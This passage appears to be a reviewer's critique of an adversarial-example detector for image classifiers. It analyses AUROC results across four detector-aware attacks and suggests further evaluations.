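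The method's average AUROC against the four detector-aware attacks was 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. The paper gives no TPR at a low FPR. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.877 would mean catching about half of the attacks at an FPR of 5%. The accuracy at a fixed threshold was 70.8%, which doesn't separate missed attacks from false alarms.

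The results by attack suggest that a better attacker could do more damage:

| Attack | Steps | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 40 | 0.885 |
| A version of AutoAttack's PGD | 100 | 0.912 |

The more steps an attack took, the easier it was to detect, even though a longer search should help the attacker if the objective is well chosen. Every attack gave the classifier's loss and the detector's term equal weight. The detector's term stops contributing once the image looks clean, while the classifier's cross-entropy loss can keep growing without limit, so the extra steps may have gone into raising the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer. Single-step FGSM may also have fooled the classifier less often, in which case its images could evade the detector more easily but fewer of them would be real successes. This is hard to check because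 the paper reports the classifier's accuracy under attack only as an average over the four attacks, 9%. Trying several weights and running the test of Zimmermann and colleagues on each attack would help identify the cause.

Testing more attack strengths would add relatively few evaluations. For the finished method at one amount of training data, each extra perturbation budget takes 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 108 evaluations. Four more budgets, from 0.5/255 to 4/255, would add 432 evaluations to the existing 2,700, a 16% increase, and the detectors wouldn't need retraining.
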